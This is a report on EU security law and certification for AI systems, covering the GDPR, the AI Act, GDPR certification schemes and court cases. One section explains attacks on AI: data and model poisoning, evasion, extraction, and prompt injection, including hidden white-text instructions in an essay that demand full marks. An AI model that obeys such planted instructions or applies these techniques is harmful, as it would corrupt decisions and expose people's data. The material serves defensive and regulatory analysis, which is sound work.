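# Security certification and security baselines for AI systems under EU law

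## The laws, the certificates and the attacks in question

Security certification is a procedure in which a body examines a product, service or organisation and attests that it meets stated security requirements. A security baseline is a minimum set of such requirements. Both matter for AI in the EU because EU law sets security duties in very general terms and leaves most of the technical content to others.

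Article 32 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep it secure. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. A company might, for example, sell schools a program that grades exam essays using a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to read and produce text. The company's engineer needs to know how to vet the training data, how many hostile inputs to try on the model before release, and which records an inspector will want to see. Neither article specifies these details, because techniques change and a village school does not need the defences of a bank. Certificates and technical standards are the main candidates for supplying the missing detail.

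### The four laws

The European Union (2016) adopted the GDPR to protect people whose personal data others process. The GDPR binds controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which process the data on a controller's behalf. It has no separate security rules for AI, but it applies to an AI system whenever the system's training data, inputs or outputs contain personal data.

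The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its main duties fall on providers, who place a system on the market or put it into service under their own name, and some fall on deployers, who use a system under their own authority. The cybersecurity requirement applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for certain listed uses, such as grading exams or screening job applicants, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, noted that little earlier research had examined the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed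 uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) gives the EU's cybersecurity agency its mandate and creates a framework in which the European Commission can adopt certification schemes for information technology. It puts no general security duty on companies, and certification is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory. A company that obtains a certificate takes on duties, such as reporting vulnerabilities discovered later. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) is a proposal to repeal and replace this law.

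The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets mandatory security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software products together with any remote data processing they need to work. It applies mainly to manufacturers, meaning those who market such products under their own name. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The law does not cover cloud services that someone other than the manufacturer designs and develops. An AI program that a customer installs is therefore much more clearly covered than one that a customer only uses through a website.

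One company can hold several of these roles at once. The seller of the essay grader is a provider under the AI Act and, if schools install the program, a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the seller also stores pupils' essays for a school, it is a processor under the GDPR and the school is the controller. The school is also the deployer under the AI Act.

### Standards, certificates and accreditation

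A law comes from the legislator, which for these four is the European Parliament and the Council. A standard is a technical document that a standards body issues once companies, public authorities and other interested groups have reached consensus on it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. A certification body issues a certificate after examining a particular product, service or organisation against a set of requirements. An accreditation body examines the certification body and confirms that it is competent to do such work. Under the Cybersecurity Act, an accreditation lasts at most five years, and the national accreditation body can revoke it sooner. A product can have a certificate from an accredited body but cannot itself be accredited, although companies sometimes advertise products that way.

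Certificates also differ in whether the certification body examined a product or an organisation's management system. A management-system certificate shows that the organisation runs a defined process for managing risk, but does not establish how secure any one of its products is. All such checks are forms of conformity assessment, which also includes a provider's checks of its own system where the law allows them.

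Several European bodies take part in this work:

- ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, advises EU institutions and member states and drafts certification schemes at the Commission's request.
- CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations that work jointly and usually appear as CEN-CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for telecommunications and other digital technology.
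- The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data protection authorities and issues guidelines on applying the GDPR.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes how some standards gain legal effect. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations, which draft and agree on a text. The Commission then assesses the text and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. A company may comply in other ways, but it must then make the whole case for compliance itself.

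The presumption covers only what the standard covers, and it does not exist until the standard is published. This is a practical problem for the AI Act. The Commission adopted its request for standards in May 2023, but three years later the cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was still a draft out for comment, with a warning on its cover not to refer to it as a European Standard.

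A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act also supports a presumption that a product meets the requirements of the certification scheme. It counts towards compliance with another EU law only if that law provides for this. ENISA's *EU Certification Cornerstone* lists the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws that refer to these certificates as a way to demonstrate compliance. The GDPR, which has its own certification system, is not on that list.

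### How attackers can reach an AI system

AI systems run on ordinary computers, so ordinary attacks work on them. A thief with a stolen password can copy the essay grader's database as easily as any other. CEN and CENELEC leave such attacks to existing security standards and deal only with the ones that AI adds, which arise from the way developers make AI systems. Programmers write the rules of conventional software, and attackers usually look for mistakes in those rules. A model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker can change that behaviour without changing the code, and there may be no faulty code to repair afterwards.

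Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. Suppose the company retrains its grader each year on essays marked by teachers. Someone who adds enough weak essays with top marks and the same odd phrase may teach the model to reward that phrase. The definition in the draft standard also covers data that a system looks up while running, such as a library of exemplary answers.

Model poisoning happens earlier in the supply chain. Few companies train a language model from scratch; most adapt a pre-trained one. If an attacker has altered the pre-trained model so that the unusual phrase already earns a high mark, the company can vet its own training data carefully and still ship a corrupted product.

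In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and gives it an adversarial example, an input that differs slightly from a normal one and causes the model to make a mistake. The draft standard's example is an image with an artificial noise pattern that misleads a recognition system. Similarly, a pupil might find by trial and error that replacing a dozen words with synonyms makes an AI grader pass a failing essay, although no human examiner would change the mark.

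Confidentiality attacks use a model's outputs to recover information that its maker meant to keep secret. CEN and CENELEC name three techniques. Membership inference finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, for instance because the model responds to it with unusual confidence. Model inversion reconstructs sensitive information from the training data, and model extraction copies the model using many of its answers. For the essay grader, the worst case might be that an outsider gets it to repeat a passage a former pupil wrote about an illness in the family.

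Prompt injection affects systems that take instructions as text. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system the instruction openly, as when a pupil tells the grader's feedback chat to ignore its rules and display the confidential marking guide. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in material that the system will read later. For example, a pupil adds a line in white type to an essay, telling the grader to award full marks, and the teacher who uploads the essay sees nothing unusual. Conventional software has a related weakness, in which a database runs a user's input as a command. Programmers prevent this by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A language model receives both as one stream of text and has no equally strict separation.

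These categories partly overlap. Placing a document with hidden instructions in the grader's library of model answers would be an indirect prompt injection and, under the draft standard's wide definition, also data poisoning.

The attacks also differ in what they put at risk. Confidentiality attacks threaten personal data when a model has learned from data about people, though the theft of model parameters or hidden instructions may hurt only the company. Data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion mainly threaten the correctness of decisions. Prompt injection can threaten both, and the harm depends on what the system can access. An attacker can obtain a false mark from a grader that can only return marks, and may also obtain pupils' files if the grader can open them and send email. The two kinds of harm can overlap, because a false mark on a named pupil's record is itself personal data.

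### Three tests for a clear baseline

A security baseline is clear if it is specific, if an outsider can check it, and if it is legally relevant.

A requirement is specific if it states what an engineer must do or what result to reach. For example, "Record the source of every training file, and confirm before each training run that no file has changed" is specific, but "Protect the training data" is not. An outsider can check a requirement if a competent auditor who had no part in building the system can establish whether the system meets it, and a second auditor would probably reach the same answer. An auditor can check a duty to run a defined set of attacks and stay below a stated failure rate, but not a duty to test the model "thoroughly".

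Both tests are close to what the JRC researchers expect of harmonised standards. They note that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, and they ask for requirements precise enough to verify. They also accept that no standard can prescribe concrete security measures in advance for every AI system. They suggest that standards set the security objectives and how to test whether they are met. A baseline can therefore specify results and still leave the choice of technique to the engineer.

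A baseline is legally relevant if meeting it changes a company's position under a law. The effect can be strong, as with a presumption of conformity, or weaker, as with certification under the GDPR. A company may use an approved GDPR certification "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance", and the authority can weigh it against everything else it knows. A code of good practice that no law mentions may still impress an inspector or a customer, but the company cannot rely on that.

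A document can pass one of these tests and fail another. Article 32 of the GDPR, for example, is binding law but far from specific, and a security firm's private checklist may be exact in every line without having any legal standing. A clear baseline can also be a low one. CEN and CENELEC state in their draft that no set of measures can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so a company may fully meet a clear baseline and still be successfully attacked.

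## What the GDPR's duty of appropriate security requires

Article 32 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's general rule on securing personal data. It requires controllers and processors to take measures that "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk". The article lists what they must consider in choosing that level but does not set it.

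### The wording of Article 32

The measures may be technical, such as encryption, or organisational, such as staff training and rules on who may open which files. In choosing them, a controller or processor must weigh:

- the state of the art, meaning the protective techniques available at the time;
- what the measures would cost;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing;
- how likely and how severe the risks are for people's rights and freedoms.

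Schmitz observes in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that laws on IT security commonly refer to the state of the art, but the GDPR does not define the term. Porcedda (2024), in *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system*, takes it to mean the most advanced state of technology. On that reading, the company behind the essay grader would have to consider the newest techniques for keeping pupils' data out of its model, although cost might justify choosing an older one.

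Article 32 concerns the risk to people, so a company's own losses do not count. Suppose a rival copies the grader's model parameters. If the parameters reveal nothing about any pupil, the theft could ruin the company without raising an issue under that article.

Article 32(2) lists the main dangers: destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, and unauthorised disclosure or access. Data poisoning fits this list when the attacker alters personal data in a training set. Evasion fits less clearly because it doesn't change the stored data, but it may still fall under "resilience" elsewhere in the article. PANELFIT's *Resilience to attack and security*, a set of guidelines on data protection in AI, includes in resilience protection against misleading inputs, such as a stop sign with small alterations that a self-driving car mistakes for a speed limit sign.

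Article 32(1) then lists four measures to take "as appropriate". A controller may omit a measure that the risk does not require, and may need others that are not listed.

- **Pseudonymisation and encryption.** Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key elsewhere. The grader's developer could do this before training, though an essay about the writer's family may identify the writer anyway.
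- **Ongoing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of systems.** For the grader, this covers the database of essays and, if the model has retained pupils' data, the model as well.
- **The ability to restore data and access after an incident.** A company that discovers poisoning needs a clean copy of its training data to return to.
- **A process for regularly testing whether the measures work.** This matters for a model that its developer retrains every year, since each new version may reveal different things.

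Of the measures listed in Article 32(1) of the GDPR, only pseudonymisation and encryption are techniques. The others are abilities or processes, and the article sets no figures for them, such as a testing interval or a tolerable failure rate. Under Article 32(3), an approved certificate can serve as one element in showing compliance. Article 32(4) requires controllers and processors to ensure that their staff handle personal data only on the controller's instructions.

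### Articles 5, 24 and 25

Article 32 details the principle in Article 5(1)(f) that personal data must have "appropriate security". Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with that principle and for being able to demonstrate compliance. Article 24 extends the duty to demonstrate compliance to the whole GDPR, and requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary. Unlike Article 32, Article 24 does not list cost or the state of the art among its factors.

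Under Article 25, on data protection by design, a controller must build in safeguards as early as when it decides how to process the data, and must keep them in place during the processing. For an AI developer, that decision includes the choice of training data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes data protection by design as an essential safeguard for authorities to assess when a company develops or deploys a model.

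All these duties fall on those who process personal data. As Porcedda points out, the GDPR regulates the use of technology rather than its development. A school that installs the essay grader on its own servers is therefore responsible for the security of its pupils' essays, even though only the seller knows how it trained the model. The seller has GDPR duties for any personal data in the training set, but writing the software does not in itself create any.

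### What a court examines after a breach

The leading case on Article 32 is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2023. A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), describes it as the Court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements. The judgment's reasoning applies to any system that processes personal data, although the case did not involve AI.

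In July 2019 the media revealed that intruders had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved any failure in the agency's security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

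The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate. Article 32 requires controllers to manage risk but not to eliminate it. The Court also reasoned that requiring controllers to demonstrate appropriate measures would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

The controller, however, bears the burden of proof. The Sofia court had put it on the claimant, but the CJEU found that this would deprive the right to compensation of much of its effect. A controller can still be liable when criminals caused the breach. To escape liability, it must prove that it is in no way responsible for the damage, for instance by showing that no security failing of its own caused the harm. Claimants must still prove that they suffered damage, which can be a well-founded fear that their data will be misused.

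Under the judgment, a national court assessing the measures first identifies the risks of a breach and their possible consequences for people, considering how likely and severe they are. It then decides whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the other factors in Article 32. The controller has some discretion, but the court must look beyond the controller's intentions and examine the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. The court does not always need an expert's report, and it cannot treat one as automatically decisive.

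For the essay grader, this makes test records very valuable. If an outsider extracted a pupil's text from the model, the company would need to show that it had identified extraction as a risk, which tests it had run, what the results were and what it had changed in response. It could not defend itself with a promise of "regular leakage tests" in a policy document.

The judgment explains how courts should review security measures but sets no threshold for adequate security. The CJEU did not rule on whether the Bulgarian agency's security was good enough. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the case, the national court decides the dispute, and other national courts facing a similar issue must follow the CJEU's interpretation. Two courts could therefore apply the same method to similar AI systems and still disagree about how much testing was enough.

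### The French recommendations for AI developers

Guidance from data protection authorities gives more technical detail. *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2024), from the French authority, the CNIL, starts from Article 32 and recommends combining a conventional security analysis with an analysis of the risks specific to AI. At the time, the CNIL considered attacks on the ordinary parts of a system, such as backups and interfaces, the most likely. For example, an attacker may find it easier to steal training data through a software flaw than to infer it from the model's answers.

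The recommendations range from exact instructions to broad aims:

| Subject | What the CNIL recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Save them in a secure format such as safetensors, because formats such as pickle make it easier to inject hostile code | Very little |
| Dataset versions | Log changes to each dataset and record which version a model learned from | How long to keep the records |
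| Sensitive data | Store them separately, for example under their own encryption, with accounts specific to the project | How large a share of sensitive data triggers this |
| Data sources | Verify that sources and labels are reliable | What counts as reliable |
| Poisoning | Check the integrity of training data regularly | How often, and what result should cause alarm |
| Security audits | Try the most common attacks on the system | Which attacks, how many attempts and what result is acceptable |
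| Outputs | Use filters or further training to reduce problematic answers | How well these must work |

An auditor could check the first two rows by looking at the company's files. The last two rows concern how the model behaves under attack, and two competent auditors might well set different pass marks for them.

Some of the CNIL's advice involves trade-offs. It recommends giving users information such as a confidence score, which helps them notice that the system may be wrong, but warns that attackers can exploit this information too. Cost and the state of the art both affect its advice on cryptographic methods that let a developer train a model on data that stay encrypted throughout. The CNIL suggests exploring these methods where relevant, but notes that they do not suit every model, that they require extra computation and that some were still under study for neural networks.

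Even the CNIL's exact instructions are not compulsory. The CNIL calls its list indicative and leaves each controller to decide which measures its own risks require. The document deals mainly with development, leaves most of deployment to later publications and does not mention prompt injection. A developer who followed all of it would have considerable evidence to show a court, but would still have to justify the choices the CNIL left open.

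### When training data can be extracted from a model

The EDPB dealt with extraction in December 2024, when it answered questions from the Irish authority. One question was whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If the essay grader's model were anonymous, the company would have no GDPR duties for the model itself, although the essays pupils feed into it would still be personal data.

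The Board answered that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries, even by accident, are both "insignificant". Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The answer therefore depends partly on who has access. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can use.

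The opinion lists evidence that authorities may consider, including how the developer selected and filtered the training data, whether it used a technique such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record, and how it tested the model. The Board names several attacks to test against, including membership inference, model inversion and regurgitation, in which a model reproduces its training data. The documentation should ideally record who ran the tests, when, how extensively and with what results. Passing these tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested, so it proves little about techniques that researchers discover later.

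Here, resistance to extraction determines whether the model contains personal data at all. Whether the model's security is appropriate is a separate question. Anonymity requires that the likelihood of extraction be insignificant for every individual, while Article 32 requires security in proportion to the risk. A model could therefore fail the anonymity test and still have appropriate security, for example because only a few trusted employees can query it. The results of extraction tests would be useful evidence on both questions.

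The opinion sets no numerical limit for "insignificant" and describes its list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. It says an authority may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability if the authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model.

### How authorities have handled AI cases

In an announcement of 1 December 2026, *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI*, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, reported a series of breach notifications from public bodies and companies. Their employees had uploaded or pasted personal data into publicly available AI tools against internal rules. Most of the organisations had issued guidelines and made staff aware of them, and Datatilsynet concluded that organisational measures alone are often insufficient. It will now look at whether organisations that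 handle a lot of personal data add technical measures where possible, and whether they check that these work, for instance by logging employees' use of AI and carrying out spot checks.

The same announcement describes a case that Datatilsynet opened about the municipality of Kerteminde in June 2026, after press coverage. The municipality had limited general access to AI on its computers to one tool, told staff not to enter personal data, and assessed the risk that they would do so anyway. Datatilsynet stressed that instructions and bans are generally not enough and reminded the municipality to take appropriate measures, including technical ones if necessary. It then closed the case without further action. The announcement does not cite Article 32, but it uses the article's distinction between technical and organisational measures and makes the general duty fairly concrete.

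Other authorities' work on AI has focused on other parts of the GDPR. The Belgian Autorité de protection des données' press release *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* (17 November 2026) announced an order against a chatbot company that had trained its models on users' sensitive data. The grounds were the lack of a valid legal basis and insufficient transparency. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of supervising AI. Its chapter of observations on AI technologies has sections on topics such as transparency, data minimisation and children, but none on security.

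Authorities fine organisations for weaknesses in conventional IT security. *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026) describes a breach in which intruders reached records on 2.2 million people and went unnoticed for three days. But such cases give AI companies little guidance on how well a model must resist poisoning or prompt injection.

### Should the duty remain open-ended?

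The main argument for open wording is that a fixed list of measures goes out of date. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A regulation that prescribed particular encryption algorithms might now require companies to use a weak one until the legislator amended it. Article 32 mentions "encryption" without naming an algorithm and refers to the state of the art, so its requirements can change without an amendment.

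Attack methods change quickly as well. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) wrote in *Offensive AI*, a September 2026 post, that AI agents have almost eliminated the interval between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They can also cut the average time between a break-in and data theft to minutes. If a fixed list gave companies a month to install security updates, a company could comply and still be exposed for most of that month. Such a list might also encourage companies to stop once they had completed every item, whereas the CJEU wants controllers to do everything in their power to prevent unlawful processing.

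The case against this approach is that a company may learn what the law required only after a breach, when a court or authority judges its choices. Something similar happened with the Danish notifications, where organisations had written rules and informed their staff, and the authority then announced that this was often not enough. Porcedda objects that no catalogue of state-of-the-art measures exists, so each controller must choose its own, which is hard in a market where buyers struggle to tell good security products from bad ones. She adds that large technology companies help write the standards, while other controllers adopt what is available. She also expects national courts that decide case by case to apply the GDPR inconsistently across the EU.

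This objection is strong but somewhat overstated. A controller can carry out the CJEU's two-stage assessment before anything goes wrong, and the CNIL's recommendations give it a place to start. Authorities can also investigate without waiting for a court case, as Datatilsynet did in Kerteminde. But a controller cannot find out in advance where the threshold lies. For example, a developer may know that it should test its model for extraction, but not whether a hundred attempts would satisfy a court or whether it would need ten thousand.

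The argument that techniques become outdated justifies keeping them out of the GDPR itself. It is much weaker against a dated list that a specialist body keeps current, which could give controllers clearer guidance without fixing techniques in legislation. Porcedda proposes a similar approach, in which the legislation would stay general and authorities with cybersecurity expertise would coordinate at EU level on which measures are appropriate. Such a list would still lag behind some discoveries. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms they had found to be weak, so even a diligent body could not yet have removed them from the list.

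## Certification under the GDPR

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR offer a way to keep detailed security requirements outside the legislation. Private organisations or public authorities write the requirements, which the GDPR calls criteria. Data protection authorities approve them, and independent bodies certify companies against them. Whoever wrote the criteria can update them without an amendment to the GDPR, but the data protection authorities must approve the new version.

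### From criteria to certificate

A company obtains a GDPR certificate at the end of a process with five steps:

1. **A scheme owner writes the criteria.** Most owners are private organisations. According to Eurosmart's *Data protection*, an industry association's summary of the procedure, authorities can also draft criteria on their own initiative.
2. **An authority or the Board approves them.** For a national scheme, the national data protection authority prepares a decision and the European Data Protection Board must give an opinion on the draft, as the EDPB (2025) explained when it assessed a German scheme. If the owner wants to offer the scheme throughout the EU, the Board itself approves the criteria, and the scheme becomes a European Data Protection Seal.
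3. **A certification body obtains accreditation.** The national accreditation body, the data protection authority or both can grant it, for at most five years. The accreditation body works from ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and from extra requirements that the data protection authority sets.
4. **The certification body examines a processing operation.** The applicant describes what it does with personal data and where that processing begins and ends. It must give the certification body all the information and access the examination requires.
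5. **The certification body issues a certificate.** It lasts at most three years and is renewable. If the holder stops meeting the requirements, the certification body or the authority must withdraw it.

The second version of Europrivacy, a seal run by the European Centre for Certification and Privacy (ECCP) in Luxembourg, went through the EU-wide procedure in 2026. Luxembourg's data protection authority submitted the criteria on 29 January, and the file was complete on 31 March. The EDPB approved the criteria on 15 April in its *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026).

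The Board assessed only the criteria. It may ask how auditors will check compliance with them, to see whether an audit is possible, but its opinion does not approve the evaluation methods. This leaves a gap for AI systems, because the result of a security test depends heavily on the method. One auditor might test the essay grader with fifty hostile essays and another with five thousand, and both would be applying criteria the Board had approved.

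### The legal effect of a certificate

Certification is voluntary. Under Article 42(4), a certificate does not reduce the responsibility of the controller or processor or limit the powers of the supervisory authorities. A certified company can therefore still face an investigation, an order or a fine over the operation that the certificate covers.

Article 32(3) allows a company to use a certificate as "an element" in demonstrating appropriate security, and Articles 24 and 25 contain similar rules for the controller's general duties and for data protection by design. Under Article 28(5), a processor can use its certificate as an element in showing that it offers the "sufficient guarantees" a controller must look for when choosing a processor. Article 83(2) requires an authority to consider approved certification when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large to make it, but the GDPR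 sets no fixed reduction.

A GDPR certificate is much weaker than a presumption of conformity, because it leaves the burden of proof with the controller instead of shifting it to the authorities.

Suppose an outsider extracts a pupil's text from the essay grader and the seller produces a certificate in court. The certificate would show that a competent third party had examined the seller's processing against approved criteria on a certain date. If those criteria did not include extraction tests, it would prove very little about extraction. Like the expert's report in the Bulgarian case, the certificate would probably not be automatically decisive, and the court would still have to examine the measures themselves.

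LDA Brandenburg's *Requirements for Data Protection Certification Schemes* (2025), the German authorities' guidance for scheme owners, sounds closer to a presumption when it says that an applicant "will be deemed GDPR-compliant" if it presents the necessary evidence for the subject of certification. But the same passage warns that an authority may use its powers at any time and may still find the processing unlawful. The authorities want schemes thorough enough to make such findings rare, but they do not rule them out.

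Besides serving as evidence, a certificate can allow a company to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Article 46 of the GDPR permits such a transfer if the recipient holds an approved certificate and makes binding commitments to protect the data. The EDPB (2026) approved a separate set of Europrivacy criteria for these recipients, known as data importers. Such a certificate does not settle whether the importer's security is appropriate under Article 32.

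### Why the certificate covers a processing operation

Article 42 provides for certification of "processing operations", the things an organisation does with personal data, such as collecting pupils' essays, marking them and storing the results. It does not provide for certifying a program or model alone. A standard that BSI, the British standards body, publishes to support Article 42 certification also excludes products and management systems.

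This fits Article 32, because the risk depends on whose data an organisation processes and for what purpose. The same language model might mark anonymous practice essays in one school and summarise psychologists' reports on named children in another. Neither school could tell from a single certificate for the model whether its own measures were appropriate.

A management-system certificate, such as one under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, is not a GDPR certificate either, but it can save work. The German authorities accept it as covering part of Article 32 if the certification body can clearly match each data protection requirement to one of the certificate's own requirements, and if the examination methods also correspond.

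The focus on processing operations causes difficulties when one model serves many controllers. Suppose two hundred schools use the essay grader.

If the seller runs the grader on its own servers, it is a processor for every school and can seek one certificate for the hosting and marking service. Each school can cite that certificate as evidence that it chose its processor carefully. The certificate does not cover what the school does itself, such as deciding which teachers may see the marks. A school that wanted its own certificate would need to have the whole chain examined, because the German authorities require a controller's certification to cover its processors and their subcontractors.

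If each school installs the grader on its own computers, the seller might not process any of the pupils' data. It would then have no marking operation to certify, although it could seek certification for training the model if the training used personal data. Each school would have to apply separately, and auditors might examine the same model two hundred times, even though none of the schools built it and few could explain it. The GDPR has no certificate that the seller could obtain once for the model and pass on to all the schools.

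Updates raise a further problem, because a certificate can last three years and the seller retrains its grader every year. Europrivacy requires a certified data importer to tell the certification body without delay about any change that could put the importer in breach of the criteria. The German authorities require processors to have a monitoring system, and they expect the certification body to inspect the system's thresholds and how it reports "substantial functional changes". A retrained model could well be such a change, but neither document specifies how much a model must change before it needs retesting.

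### What Europrivacy requires

The security requirements discussed here come from ECCP's *Europrivacy Main Criteria for Data Importer Certification under Art. 46 GDPR* (2026). The Board's register lists a technical document with the same code and version number for the general Europrivacy seal, which an EU company would normally seek.

Some of the criteria are exact. The applicant must back up personal data at least once a week and test at least once a year that it can recover them. It must enable HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, by default, and install antivirus software on the servers and devices it uses for the processing. It must also keep an up-to-date register of employees who can access personal data. Two auditors checking these requirements would very probably reach the same result.

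Encryption, pseudonymisation and multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, are compulsory only if the applicant concludes from its own risk assessment that they are needed. The same applies to penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. An applicant that needs a penetration test must justify its scope and frequency, record the results and have a procedure for dealing with them. ECCP sets no minimum number of attacks and no pass mark.

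In its introduction, ECCP presents Europrivacy as designed to assess processing that uses innovative technologies such as AI. None of the criteria that follow mentions AI. Several are relevant to the attacks on AI systems all the same, if an auditor reads them broadly:

| Attack | Closest Europrivacy requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Assess the risk that someone alters personal data unlawfully, and log changes to the data | Whether to search training data for hostile entries that arrived through normal channels |
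| Model poisoning | Assess the security measures of processors | Whether to examine a downloaded model, whose maker is usually not a processor |
| Evasion | Assess the risks of the processing itself | Whether to test the model with adversarial examples |
| Confidentiality attacks | Assess the risk of disclosure, and show that nobody can link anonymised data to a person | Which extraction tests to run on a model, and what result is acceptable |
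| Prompt injection | Limit access to what each task needs, and run a penetration test if the risk assessment requires one | Whether the test includes hostile instructions hidden in text |

The first version of Europrivacy, which the EDPB approved in October 2022, came with ECCP's *Complementary Contextual Checks and Controls* (2024). This document was meant to add technical detail through requirements specific to a sector or a technology, and one of its checks dealt with cookies. The EDPB noted in 2026 that it had never approved these checks and that ECCP had left them out of the new file. ECCP still offers additional criteria and resources on its website, which may help an applicant prepare but do not have the legal standing of the approved criteria.

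The main argument for Europrivacy is that its general wording can cover new attacks. Applicants must use a repeatable method to assess risks, review the assessment at least once a year and whenever new risks emerge, and consider whether their measures match the state of the art. A technical expert must also review the measures. If the seller of an essay grader had never considered prompt injection, a certification body that understood language models could reasonably refuse it a certificate.

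Another certification body might accept a risk assessment that dealt only with stolen passwords and lost laptops. ECCP requires the certification body to have access to adequate expertise, but doesn't define what that means for AI. Europrivacy is therefore specific and easy to check for much of conventional IT security, but neither specific nor easy to check for attacks against models. Its legal relevance in both areas may mislead buyers, who could take a certificate for an AI service as proof that someone had tried to attack the model and failed.

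ECCP also has a scheme for AI, called AIA Cert. *Preparing for the AI Act* (Tassone, 2026) describes it as helping organisations assess their AI governance against the AI Act and international principles. Tassone, who works for a consultancy, recommends Europrivacy as part of a company's preparation for the AI Act. AIA Cert may help with that preparation, but an assessment against the AI Act does not have the effects of a GDPR certificate.

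### What the German authorities require

The German authorities' document, version 3.0 of 17 November 2025, sets minimum requirements for anyone who designs a certification scheme and wants German approval. A company cannot be certified against it directly.

For each provision of the GDPR, the document sets out what the criteria must cover and how the certification body must verify it. Under the criteria for Article 32, the applicant needs a complete description of its data, a level of security that matches the risk, and a process for regularly testing whether its measures work. These requirements add little to the wording of the article and include no testing intervals or failure rates.

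The document sets much stricter requirements for how auditors work. They must compare the security the measures provide with the security the data need, and must not rely on paperwork alone. The authorities require on-site inspections and interviews, and unannounced visits for some measures. To check whether a company can keep its systems running, auditors may go as far as "simulating internal and external incidents such as intentional attacks". They may also use penetration tests. The applicant must give auditors enough technical or physical access to find out whether the measures work.

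With this approach, an auditor could find weaknesses that a review of documents would miss. To simulate an attack on the essay grader, the auditor could upload essays containing hidden instructions and check the marks they receive. But the section on Article 32 does not mention this or any other attack specific to AI, so the auditor would have to think of it. The auditor would also have to decide whether three successful attacks in a thousand were acceptable.

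As a baseline for AI, the German document is less specific than Europrivacy about the measures a company must take. It does more to ensure that an auditor can check those measures, though it cannot guarantee that two auditors will agree on the result. Its legal relevance is indirect, through its effect on which schemes the German authorities will approve. An AI company that followed it without obtaining a certificate would gain only useful documentation.

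The authorities accept that a scheme for a particular field or form of processing may need additional requirements. A scheme owner could therefore write criteria better suited to language models, specifying a list of attacks, a minimum number of attempts and a maximum success rate, and submit them for approval. Such criteria could do well on all three tests of a clear baseline if the owner kept the list of attacks current.

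### How many schemes exist

The EDPB's public register, *Mécanismes de certification et labels et marques*, had 17 entries on 5 December 2026 but covered only about ten distinct schemes. At least two entries concern the accreditation of certification bodies, and several schemes appear more than once because the register includes older versions and lists national and EU approvals separately.

Three of them have approval as EU-wide seals:

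- **Europrivacy** is open to controllers and processors in almost any sector, and has the additional version for data importers.
- **EuroPriSe** covers processors only, so the seller of a hosted essay grader could apply but a school could not apply for its own processing.
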